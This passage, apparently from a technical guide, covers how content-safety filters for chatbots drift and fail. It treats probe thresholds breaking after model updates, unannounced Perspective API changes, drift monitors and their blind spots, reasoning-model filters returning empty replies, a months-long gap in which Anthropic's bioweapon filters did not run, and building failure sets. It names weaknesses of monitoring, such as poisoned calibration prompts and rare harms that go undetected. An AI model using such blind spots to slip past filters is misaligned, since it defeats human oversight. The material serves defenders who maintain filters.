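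The other suspected cause was the range of topics, since people ask chatbots about far more than teenagers' daily lives. Zhang and Ren ran the detector over the logs and had people check what it flagged. They added the false alarms to the training data as a third, neutral class, and also added some confirmed cases of self-harm. The retrained detector caught 83 of the 89 items and raised about 18 false alarms instead of 74. A two-class version, trained with the logged false alarms in place of the teenagers' posts, caught 85 and raised about 28. Its examples of self-harm still came only from Reddit, so the teenagers' posts had probably caused many of the earlier misses.

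These results may be inflated because the new training examples came from the same logs as the test items, and the paper describes no step to keep the two apart. In the last experiment, the detectors had low precision and recall on two public benchmarks. Zhang and Ren attribute this to wrong labels and too few examples of self-harm.

Labelling a sample of chatbot logs before launch would have revealed the original detector's problem. Comparing each week's traffic with the first week's would not have revealed it, because the detector could fail without any change in the traffic.

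### Why a model update can break a probe

A filter that reads only a user's message gives it the same score whichever model it protects. A probe reads the model's activations instead and computes

score = w · h(x) + b

where h(x) stands for the activations that message x produces, and w and b are numbers fixed in training. An update to the model changes h, so the same message can get a different score even though the probe and its threshold are the same as before.

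Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change. They trained classifiers to recognise toxic news-site comments, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model) from two Qwen models. They then added noise to the embeddings of the test comments. With noise below 1%, the classifiers ranked comments almost as well as before, losing less than 5% of their ROC AUC. With noise above 2%, their AUC fell from 85–90% to about 50%, little better than guessing.

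Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had a confidence above 0.8. The classifier labels a comment toxic if its score is above zero, and bases its confidence on how far the score is from zero. Noise often pushes scores across zero without bringing them closer to it, so the classifier's confidence in the wrong verdict is just as high. An operator who monitored average confidence could easily miss the failure.

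The figure of 2% makes the classifiers sound more fragile than they are. In the paper's formula, the random noise has that size in each of about 900 coordinates, which together move an embedding by about 60% of its length. This turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, whereas the paper gives one degree. The researchers also caution that real updates may behave differently from their simulation. Random noise scrambles the order of the scores, while an update may shift most of them in the same direction.

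### When the threshold fails but the ranking holds

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested 16 real updates between public models of up to nine billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the older model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the newer model. They repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. They say a filter "fails closed" if its false positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

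The threshold failed closed in ten comparisons and open in one, but AUC never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises or falls by the same amount. The table illustrates this with invented scores that follow a bell curve. Harmful prompts score, on average, three standard deviations above harmless ones.

| | Before the update | All scores rise by one standard deviation | All scores fall by one standard deviation |
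|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Recall | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| ROC AUC | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The one real case of failing open looks much like the last column. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUC fell only from 97.8% to 97.3%. The largest failure in the other direction came from an update that turned the Mistral-7B base model into a chat model and raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%.

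Eight of the ten cases of failing closed come from the first round of nine comparisons, where nearly all the updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions. Operators of a running chatbot would rarely make that change. In the second round, most of the updates were to models that already followed instructions, and the threshold failed in three of nine comparisons, twice closed and once open. The two rounds also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not be the only reason for the difference. One case of failing open is too few to estimate how common it is.

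Most of the damage came from changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores. In the second round, these two numbers accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, which included several layers of each model. Updates intended to make a model safer may be especially disruptive. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data, the false positive rate was typically off target by a factor of about 10, compared with 1.6 after 25 steps of general training. However, Shire and Kim did only one training run of each kind.

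A team can repair the threshold without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the value that again flags 1% of them. In the first round, this brought the false positive rate to within 2% of its target in every comparison. It didn't always restore recall. For the Mistral base model, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

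### Perspective's unannounced updates

If an outside company runs the classifier, it can change the classifier without the user knowing. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a free classifier, in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments. Researchers used it to measure toxicity, for example when building RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text.

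Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, had Perspective rescore these openings in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5, the usual cutoff for "toxic", fell to 11,676, from 21,744 in the original scores from 2020 or earlier. The texts were the same, so the classifier must have changed. A publisher who hid everything above 0.5 would have hidden about half as many of these texts as before without changing any setting.

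Perspective's update also changed earlier research results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for low toxicity. The toxicity score of a recently published method for making models less toxic fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, and the researchers found no announcement that explained the change. Anyone who compared a new method's scores with older published ones could have mistaken the update for progress. The rescoring doesn't show which version of Perspective was more accurate, and the older one may have over-flagged harmless text.

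*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or letting them stay on an old version, so even researchers who reported their threshold couldn't identify exactly which classifier they had used. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare a successor with Perspective on those texts.

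Other services can have the same problem. OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. Operators can keep a fixed copy of an open filter such as Llama Guard, but its verdicts also depend on the policy text in its prompt, so teams need to version that text as carefully as the model. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts for benchmarks. Operators can do the same to detect drift, because any change in those scores must come from the classifier or its settings.

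### A product launch that brings in teenagers

A single event can cause several kinds of drift. If a chatbot company launches a product for teenagers, new topics and slang change p(x), and the share of conversations about self-harm may change too. Whether p(y | x) changes depends on what information about the user the filter receives.

Suppose the policy forbids strict diet plans for minors but allows them for adults. If 5% of the people who ask for such a plan are minors, 5% of the requests are violations. If the launch raises the share of minors to 40%, then 40% of the requests are violations, even if their wording is the same. For a filter that reads only the message, this is concept shift, even though no rule has changed. For a filter that also receives the user's age, the correct verdict for each age is unchanged, and only the share of minors has grown. Giving the filter the user's age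 is therefore a better repair than retraining it on messages alone.

Knowing a user's age doesn't help if the filter hasn't learned which risks matter for young people. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing filters on 12,449 conversation snippets between young people and chatbots, some real and some synthetic. F1 scores ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.73 for Aegis, an open filter. The real snippets came from only 15 participants, who chose which conversations to share, so the filters may score differently in a real launch. Many of the risks, such as relying on a chatbot for emotional support, are also missing from the policies that these filters enforce. Passing such a conversation is correct under those policies, but it counts as a miss once the operator adopts a policy for teenagers that covers the risk.

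### A policy rewrite

Suppose a company adds a new category to its policy, and 500 of the service's million daily messages fall into it. The existing filter already blocks 25 of them, which counted as over-blocks under the old policy. Recall immediately falls from 80% (800 of 1,000 harmful messages) to 55% (825 of 1,500), and misses rise from 200 to 675 a day. Traffic, scores and the block rate are the same as the day before, so monitoring only those can't detect the change.

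A planned rewrite of the policy affects the people the filter protects in the same way as an unforeseeable change, although some definitions of drift include only unforeseeable changes. The operator knows the date of a planned rewrite, so they can write new training examples and relabel the gold set before the new policy takes effect. If the labellers keep using the old policy, the audit will still show a recall of 80%.

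A chart that shows recall dropping from 80% to 55% after the policy rewrite compares two different standards, because the 475 messages a day in the new category that the filter used to pass were correct passes under the old policy. If the team relabels an earlier audit sample under the new policy, recall will be about 55% there too. The filter is as good as it was, but the company now expects it to catch more. The same problem occurs when a vendor changes the categories of a ready-made filter. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparisons because Meta had changed its list of hazards between releases, so a difference in verdicts could have come from the policy as well as the model.

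## Detecting drift without labelled data

Operators can measure a fall in recall directly from labelled messages, but collecting enough labels is slow and expensive. They therefore also track quantities that they can calculate for all messages without labels, such as the block rate, the distribution of scores, the filter's internal representations of messages, disagreement with a second filter, and the filter's own estimate of its errors. None of these measures recall, but operators can use a change in any of them to decide when to label a new sample.

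The block rate is the easiest signal to track. In the earlier example of a million messages a day, a fall in recall from 80% to 60% reduced the number of blocked messages by only 200 a day. Even with perfectly steady traffic, two days' counts typically differ by about 145 by chance, so a one-day drop of 200 is weak evidence that recall has fallen. Over a week, the drop adds up to 1,400, while the typical chance difference between two weeks' counts is only about 385, so the drop would stand out if real traffic were that steady.

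### Comparing two sets of scores

The block rate depends only on how many scores reach the threshold, so it misses changes elsewhere in the distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares whole distributions. The operator stores m scores from a reference period and compares them with the n most recent scores. For any value x, F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, and the KS statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

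D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 65% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, D is at least 0.25. When both sets come from the same distribution, D exceeds this critical value only about 5% of the time:

critical value = 1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m))

With 100 scores in each window, the critical value is about 0.19, so a gap of 0.25 would raise an alarm.

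Harmful messages have little effect on D because they are rare. If they make up 1% of traffic and every one drops from the highest possible score to the lowest, no point on the curve moves by more than 0.01. The critical value falls to 0.01 only when each window holds about 37,000 scores. The table applies the same calculation to other changes, including some from earlier examples.

| Change | Gap D | Scores needed in each window |
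|---|---|---|
| A model update raises the false positive rate from 1% to 15% | at least 0.14 | about 190 or fewer |
| The filter scores harmful messages differently; they are 1% of traffic | at most 0.01 | at least 37,000 |
| The same, but they are 0.1% of traffic | at most 0.001 | at least 3.7 million |
| Recall falls from 80% to 60%; harmful messages are 0.1% of traffic | 0.0002 at the threshold | up to 92 million |
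| The policy changes but the traffic and filter do not | 0 | no number is enough |

A score monitor can quickly detect a change that affects much of the traffic, such as the Mistral update that Shire and Kim tested (first row). It is nearly useless for detecting a moderate rise in misses when harm is rare. On a service with a million messages a day, collecting the 92 million scores needed for each window would take three months. The monitor also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, since a popular new homework topic may move the scores as much as an attack does.

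Monitoring parts of the traffic separately helps detect changes that affect only some of them. If one language accounts for 2% of messages, even a complete change in its scores moves the overall D by at most 0.02, but D calculated for that language alone could reach 1.

### Adding up small changes

A small change that persists is easier to detect by accumulating evidence over time. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with a running total:

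S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is how far today's value lies above normal, in standard deviations. The operator subtracts a small allowance k each time so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up, and raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit h. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls.

Suppose the daily block rate normally has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, and its average then rises permanently by that amount. A rule that raises an alarm when a single day is three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 days on average to detect the change. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would take about ten. If the daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm only about once every two and a half years.

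The fall in recall from 80% to 60% lowers the block rate by 0.02 percentage points, or 0.4 standard deviations. A CUSUM tuned to a change of that size would take about six weeks to detect it, with false alarms equally rare. An alarm still would not show that recall had fallen, since an equally small drop in the false positive rate would lower the block rate by the same amount.

### Embeddings, a second filter and the filter's own estimate

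Two sets of messages can have the same scores but be about different things. To detect this, an operator can compare the messages' embeddings. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the recent set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The result rises above zero if recent messages resemble each other more than they resemble older ones. This can reveal new slang that the filter scores as harmless, but harmless new topics also raise the result.

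A second filter gives more specific information. When two filters enforce the same policy and disagree about a message, one of them must be wrong. The rates are related as follows:

disagreement rate = error rate of A + error rate of B − 2 × share of messages that both get wrong

This method cannot detect errors that both filters make, because they cause no disagreement. In Karne's study, gpt-oss-safeguard also passed 108 of the 177 answered indirect requests that WildGuard missed, so an operator who used it to check WildGuard would find only the other 69 through disagreement. The check would also produce many false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of the other, the second would flag about 9,900 harmless messages a day that the first had passed.

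The filter's own scores can also yield an estimate of its misses. If the scores are calibrated, 30% of the messages that score 0.3 are violations, and likewise for every other score. The expected number of misses is then the sum of the scores of all passed messages:

estimated misses = Σ s

In the example, that sum would be 200 on the first day. Suppose users then reword 200 of the messages that the filter used to catch, and the new versions score close to zero. The filter now catches 600 harmful messages and misses 400, but the sum for passed messages is still about 200. The estimated recall is 600 out of 800, or 75%, while the true recall is 60%. The estimate is too high because the scores are not calibrated for the new wording, which a team can discover only by labelling some of the reworded messages.

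### A test with four filters and five shifts

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested KS monitoring on four safety filters. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma have 8 and 9 billion. Each test stream started with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts from one of five collections:

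- harmful requests that a language model had paraphrased
- harmful requests in Singlish, a colloquial form of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages placed inside long texts
- jailbreak prompts from public databases
- harmful requests followed by strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised to fool a filter

The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. It repeated the comparison as new scores arrived, so the textbook critical value, which is meant for a single comparison, would have caused too many false alarms. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. In a related experiment with DeBERTa and a reference of 100 scores, calibrating this way raised the threshold from 0.19 to 0.29. With only 50 streams, the threshold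 is imprecise because it depends mainly on the two most extreme streams.

Leong ran every combination of filter and shift with 20 random seeds and both window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. A detection counted as valid only if the alarm came after the switch and the monitor raised no alarm in a matching stream without a switch. By this measure, 694 runs (86.8%) succeeded. The monitor raised an alarm at some point in every shifted stream, so the 106 failures were all due to false alarms, either before the switch or in the matching stream.

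With windows of 100, the alarm came about 40 messages after the switch on average. The delay depended on the filter and the shift. Averaged over both window sizes, it ranged from 24 messages for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish. Paraphrases took 28 to 35 messages to trigger an alarm with the two small filters and 70 to 86 with the large ones. A team that replaces its filter therefore can't assume the monitor will react as fast as before.

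As Leong acknowledges, the 86.8% measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a decline in a filter's accuracy. Each stream went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a perfect filter would give the harmful prompts much higher scores, so the monitor would raise an alarm.

Problems with the test material also show that the monitor reacts to more than harm. The software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so the filters received only the harmless part of 200 of the 300 long texts. The monitor still raised alarms after 25 to 47 messages on average, although the filters received harmful passages from the other 100. Among the Singlish examples, 20 to 30% were refusals from the language model that was supposed to rewrite the requests, and these may also have moved the scores.

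### Rarer changes and mixed traffic

In live traffic, ordinary messages far outnumber new kinds of harmful ones. Leong simulated this by replacing only some of the harmless scores with higher ones drawn from a bell curve. The KS monitor with windows of 100 detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when the new scores made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM reached the same detection rate at 4%, but took about 930 messages. In the example of a million messages a day, all harmful messages make up 0.1% of traffic, so even 4% would be forty times that.

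Enlarging the reference set is an easy way to improve detection. In another test, Leong gradually raised the share of paraphrased harmful prompts to 30%. The KS monitor detected the change in four of ten streams with 100 reference scores and in all ten with 500. Extra reference scores make the comparison less noisy and, in this test, lowered the alarm threshold from 0.29 to 0.19.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle on a busy service. In the main experiment, Text-Moderation raised false alarms on 2.0% of harmless 500-message streams, the lowest rate, and DeBERTa on 9.5%, the highest. A service that handles a million messages a day would process 2,000 such streams, so at these rates its team would get between 40 and 190 false alarms a day. The true rates could be higher, because some of the harmless prompts in this test were also used to set the thresholds.

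Mixed traffic makes the problem worse. Leong set a threshold for DeBERTa using harmless prompts from one source, then ran the monitor on a mixture that included general questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams, mainly because of the creative writing. Setting the threshold on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. Leong tested only DeBERTa this way, but any team can calibrate on a sample of its own traffic.

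It is less clear whether CUSUM can handle mixed traffic. Its false alarm rate rose to 100% in one run but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another, and Leong did not find out why the runs differed. CUSUM detected rare changes in the simulation, but given these results, that is not yet a good reason to rely on it in production.

Leong tested MMD on prompt embeddings in 120 streams, and it detected the change in all of them at the first full window of new prompts. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10%, based on only 30 harmless windows per filter. The streams switched completely to new material, so the result doesn't show that MMD can find a few harmful messages among many harmless ones.

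For services whose harmless traffic changes over time, Leong recommends updating the reference set regularly. This should reduce false alarms, but it can also hide a slow decline in recall. If recall falls slightly each week and the reference is always last week's traffic, no single comparison will show much change. To detect such a decline, a team can also keep a fixed reference set from the date of its last labelled audit. Leong advises investigating alarms rather than using them to trigger automatic enforcement.

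### Filters that return no score

A drift statistic can mislead if the filter fails to return a score and the software fills one in. Leong found such a failure when using three reasoning models as filters: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leong asked each model to rate the risk of a message from 0 to 1 and limited its output to 16 tokens, which are short pieces of text. The models' hidden reasoning used up the limit before they could write a rating, so each model returned an empty reply to all 100 test prompts. With a limit of 500 tokens, they gave valid ratings for 99 or 100 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

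Leong's software read an empty reply as a score of 1.0, the highest risk. In an early comparison of 31 models, 12 therefore appeared to rate every message as dangerous, and Leong at first suspected their training. If the default had been 0, the same fault would have let every harmful message through. A KS monitor would detect the fault if all scores suddenly became 0 or 1. But if the token limit was already in place when the operator collected the reference scores, the reference and current windows contain the same default value, and the KS statistic D is 0.

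The failure is harder to notice when it mainly affects harmful messages. o3 gave valid ratings to half of the simple harmless prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but needed a limit of 117 to do the same for harmful prompts. The harmful prompts were also longer and ended in strings of attack characters, so it isn't clear which difference raised the limit they needed. At 80 tokens, o3 rated only 13% of the harmful prompts, but Leong's fitted curve implies it would rate over 99% of the harmless ones. An operator who checked that limit on ordinary traffic would see almost no empty replies.

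A higher token limit doesn't always solve the problem. With at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave harmless prompts a risk of 0 but returned no valid rating for any of ten harmful ones. Leong recommends treating empty replies as failures rather than as verdicts that a message is safe. The operator can count them separately, then retry the message, send it to another filter or block it. Empty replies may be concentrated among harmful messages, so the messages that produced them are also worth sampling for labels.

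### 133 million exchanges without a filter

Sometimes a filter doesn't run at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed such a gap in the company's filters against biological weapons. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, roughly 400,000 a day. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

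A flag meant only for internal use caused the gap by switching off both the blocking and the logging. Without logged scores, a drift monitor would have had nothing to compare. The gap had also existed since the filters were first deployed, so a chart of this traffic would have shown no sudden drop.

Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic could review them later. It had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

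The small number is reassuring, but it comes from another classifier, whose own misses are unknown. The exposure was also serious because outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Constantin reports that Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic has since corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company's main worry, according to the same post, is that the incident makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. The report itself describes a similar failure in a different kind of filter, meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data. Those filters had been misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

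An operator can look for such gaps by measuring coverage:

coverage = messages with a valid filter verdict ÷ messages that the protected model processed

The two counts need to come from separate systems, because the filter's log can't include messages that never reached the filter. The operator also needs to calculate coverage for each product, platform and type of account. A company-wide average could stay close to 100% while one platform had no protection.

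Coverage shows whether a filter returned a verdict, but not whether the system acted on it. To test that, the operator can regularly take a message that the filter is known to block and send it through every route to the model, including routes with special permissions. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, such a message would have reached the model on the first day.

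## Turning failures into training data

A drift alarm gives a team a reason to look for misses, but retraining a filter takes labelled examples of what it gets wrong. Teams gather known misses and over-blocks in a failure set. Most mistakes in building this set make the retrained filter look better in tests than it is in use.

In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot to write his ex a friendly note mentioning that he knows when she leaves work. The policy forbids helping people intimidate others, but the request contains no threat. The filter gives the request a low score, and the chatbot writes the note.

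### Where misses come from

A random audit could find this request, but only by luck if one in 4,900 messages that pass the filter is harmful. User reports depend on someone noticing, and the woman who receives the note can't know that a chatbot wrote it. Incidents such as a police inquiry reveal serious cases, usually after the harm is done. Testers who attack the filter can find weaknesses earlier, but only the ones they think to test.

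Once the team has one miss, it can search for others like it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the Bluesky audit, measured how much such a search finds. It started from 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled and found the 1,000 unlabelled posts closest to them in meaning. People judged 34.6% of these unsafe, compared with 2.7% of 1,000 random posts, a rate about 13 times as high. But because the search starts from violations the service already recognises, it will rarely lead to a new kind of harm.

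### Sorting, labelling and matching

Suppose the search finds 30 requests like the one about the note. Before adding them to the training data, the team needs to know why the filter passed them, because retraining is the right fix for only some causes.

| Cause of the miss | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The filter never ran | The log has no verdict | Fix the routing |
| The evidence was outside the message | Labellers need earlier turns to see the harm | Give the filter more context |
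| The threshold was too high | The score was just below it | Reset the threshold |
| The policy doesn't cover the case | Labellers can't find a rule that applies | Rewrite the policy |
| The filter doesn't recognise the wording | A clear violation got a low score | Add training examples |
| Old training labels were wrong | Similar training items carry the label "harmless" | Correct the labels, then retrain |

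Labellers need to see all the information that the right verdict depends on. A parent who shares custody may have a good reason to mention when an ex leaves work, but so might someone planning to stalk an ex, and the labeller may need the earlier conversation to tell which request this is. The team should also record which version of the policy the labeller applied, since a policy rewrite can reverse the verdict.

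Automated labellers need context too. Jha and colleagues, who built the Indian maternal health assistant MATRI, used a language model to grade its answers. At first, the model's grades matched experts' grades only 68.3% of the time. It marked India's medical guidelines as errors, penalised admissions of uncertainty and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. Agreement improved substantially once the researchers gave the model the guideline passages behind each answer and asked whether those passages supported the answer's claims.

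Suppose 18 of the 30 requests turn out to be violations, and 12 of those come from one user who kept rewording the same request. If all 12 go into the training set with equal weight, that user's style will dominate what the filter learns about intimidation. The team can remove near-copies or limit how many examples come from one person.

The training data also needs harmless examples that closely resemble the violations. A request for a friendly note telling an ex "I'll pick up our son when you leave work" shares most of its words with the harmful one. Without such examples, the filter may learn to block any request that mentions an ex and a workplace. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had annotators make similar pairs for hate speech by changing a text just enough to reverse its label. They might replace the targeted group with "the local council", negate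 the attack, or quote it in order to criticise it. Karne's training experiment also depended on harmless requests at every level of explicitness.

### Keeping related examples on one side

The team sets aside some of its examples to test the repaired filter. If it assigns each example to the test set at random with a 20% chance, the 12 rewordings have a 93% chance of being split between the training and test sets. The filter can then pass part of the test by recognising a request nearly identical to one it was trained on. To prevent this, the team groups related examples and assigns whole groups to training or testing.

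Even a shared author between training and test examples can inflate a classifier's score. Vidgen and colleagues' classifier did well when the same annotators had written both sets of entries, but its performance dropped substantially when the researchers held out some annotators' entries for testing. They used held-out annotators in all their later evaluations. Examples used to set the threshold also need to be kept separate from the training data. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a procedure for maintaining filters that uses each labelled item either for training or for calibrating the threshold, never both.

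*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rules at Uber, for the filter that keeps the company's AI assistants to their intended jobs. The filter is a language model with a written list of permitted requests and replies, so the team usually repairs it by editing the list rather than retraining the model. Before editing, the team divides its examples into a discovery pool, which it may use to find changes, and held-out pools for validating them. It keeps messages from related conversations together in one pool, and does the same with near-duplicates and with variants of one attack campaign.

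A stronger model labels examples from live traffic. It sees the interaction and the assistant's permitted functions, but not the filter's verdict, because it might follow that verdict. People then decide the cases where the model and the filter disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, since both can make the same mistake. Another model groups the errors in the discovery pool and drafts changes to the list, but it can't alter labels or approve its own proposals.

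Pal and colleagues tested this kind of revision on a benchmark of messages to and from four imaginary assistants. One round of edits, guided by the filter's errors, cut the share of forbidden messages it missed from 9.9% to 4.7%, but that comparison used the same messages that had guided the edits. In a fairer test, the original list missed 11.0% of forbidden messages in one half of the benchmark, and a revised list missed 4.8% in the other half.

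The gain is probably real, but even this test may overstate it. Only 1,725 of the benchmark's 2,076 main messages are distinct, and 582 came from templates. The paper mentions no step to keep copies of a message, or messages from the same template, in the same half, although Uber's own rules for production data would require one.

### Why a failure set can't give an error rate

The same message can appear in an audit sample and a failure set, but the team can use only the audit sample to estimate a rate for all traffic, because the failure set contains only the errors the team happened to find.

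An error rate measured on a failure set can be misleading. At the service with a million messages a day, the filter makes 10,190 errors a day (200 misses and 9,990 over-blocks), an error rate of about 1%. If the team collects 500 misses and 500 over-blocks, the filter's error rate on that set is 100%, because the set contains only errors. A much better or much worse filter would also have a 100% error rate on a set of its own errors.

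After retraining, the filter might catch 90% of similar misses that the team held out. The effect on traffic depends on how common those kinds of miss are:

| | The known kinds cause 160 of 200 daily misses | The known kinds cause 40 of 200 daily misses |
|---|---|---|
| Misses that the update prevents | 144 | 36 |
| Misses that remain | 56 | 164 |
| Recall after the update | 94.4% | 83.6% |

The failure set doesn't show which column applies. Both columns also assume the new filter still catches the 800 messages the old one caught. The failure set can't be used to test that assumption because it contains none of those messages.

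Majumdar and colleagues' data show the same problem in a real system. Bluesky's moderation service has a recall of 100% on the unsafe posts it had labelled and 0% on the similar posts it had not, because the researchers selected the posts by whether the service had labelled them. Only the random sample provides evidence of the service's recall across the platform.

The team can add misses from an audit to the failure set. These are valuable because nobody chose them for resembling known problems. But once the filter has trained on them, the team needs a new audit sample to measure recall.

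### Weekly reviews at a maternal health service

MATRI's operators review its conversations every week and acknowledge the limits of what these reviews can establish. The assistant launched on WhatsApp in January 2026. About 15,000 users in a randomised comparison sent it about 17,000 substantive messages in their first 14 days of access. For each review, the team removes duplicates, greetings and bare acknowledgements. Reviewers then note whether each message is a standalone question, a fragment of a conversation or a reply to something the assistant asked, because a one-word answer is hard to interpret without the question.

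Next, the reviewers assess safety by recording emergencies the assistant may have missed and cases it escalated correctly or unnecessarily. They also record technical faults, such as wrong calculations, failures to use earlier parts of the conversation, or searches that found the wrong guideline. A simple count of bad answers would not distinguish these causes. The reviewers then report recurring patterns, typical examples and recommended changes to the system.

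Jha and colleagues don't calculate an error rate from these reviews. The reviewers' risk labels are not clinical judgements, and the protocol changed as the team discovered new kinds of failure. A rise in recorded misses from one month to the next could mean that reviewers had learned what to look for.

The pre-launch test shows why it helps to record more than "missed" or "caught". Of the 31 cases that MATRI failed to escalate, 27 needed same-day care and four were immediate emergencies. Another 14 immediate emergencies counted as caught, although the assistant had treated them as less urgent than they were. A failure set built only from missed escalations would leave those 14 out.

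### How OpenAI chose what to label

Collecting examples of rare harms is slow if you wait for failures to turn up. Active learning speeds this up by using the current classifier to choose which unlabelled items people should label next. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for an early version of its moderation service. OpenAI has since replaced that classifier, but the paper is still unusually specific about how a company built a filter from its own traffic.

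The team drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest classifier. It then chose some items for labelling at random, some because a high score in at least one category made them likely violations, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. To keep one source from dominating, the team weighted groups of items by the square root of their size, so a group with 100 times as many items as another got only ten times the weight.

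In an experiment, the researchers trained a first classifier on 6,000 public examples and then ran three rounds of selection. In each, they scored 500,000 production items and labelled about 2,000. They compared active learning with random selection:

| Category | Share of random items | Share of items chosen by active learning | Expected finds in 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 → 511 |
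| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 → 198 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 → 37 |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | under 1 → 13 |
| Any violation | 3.4% | about 40% | 68 → about 800 |

For the rarest category, a round of random selection would often have produced no examples. After three rounds, the classifier trained with active learning was better in every category. However, reading the 40% as prevalence would overstate prevalence about twelvefold.

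The method can miss the violations that a failure set most needs. A violation that the classifier confidently classifies as harmless has a score near zero, so neither the high-score rule nor the uncertainty rule will select it. Only the random part of the sample could include the request for the friendly note. A team that drops the random part to save money will keep improving its filter on the kinds of harm the filter already partly detects.

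OpenAI also searched for wrong labels in its training data. It periodically split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. People audited a random portion of the items where the model disagreed with the existing label, and if more than 30% of those audited had wrong labels, the team had all the disputed items labelled again. Relabelling these items is safer than deleting them, because sometimes the label is right and the model is wrong, and those items are some of the best training examples.

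To check its annotators' work, OpenAI had auditors review twenty items in each category: ten that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be violations. The second group reveals violations that annotators missed, but not those the classifier also missed. OpenAI didn't rely on overall agreement, which is high whenever most items are plainly harmless.

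### Paying people to defeat the classifier

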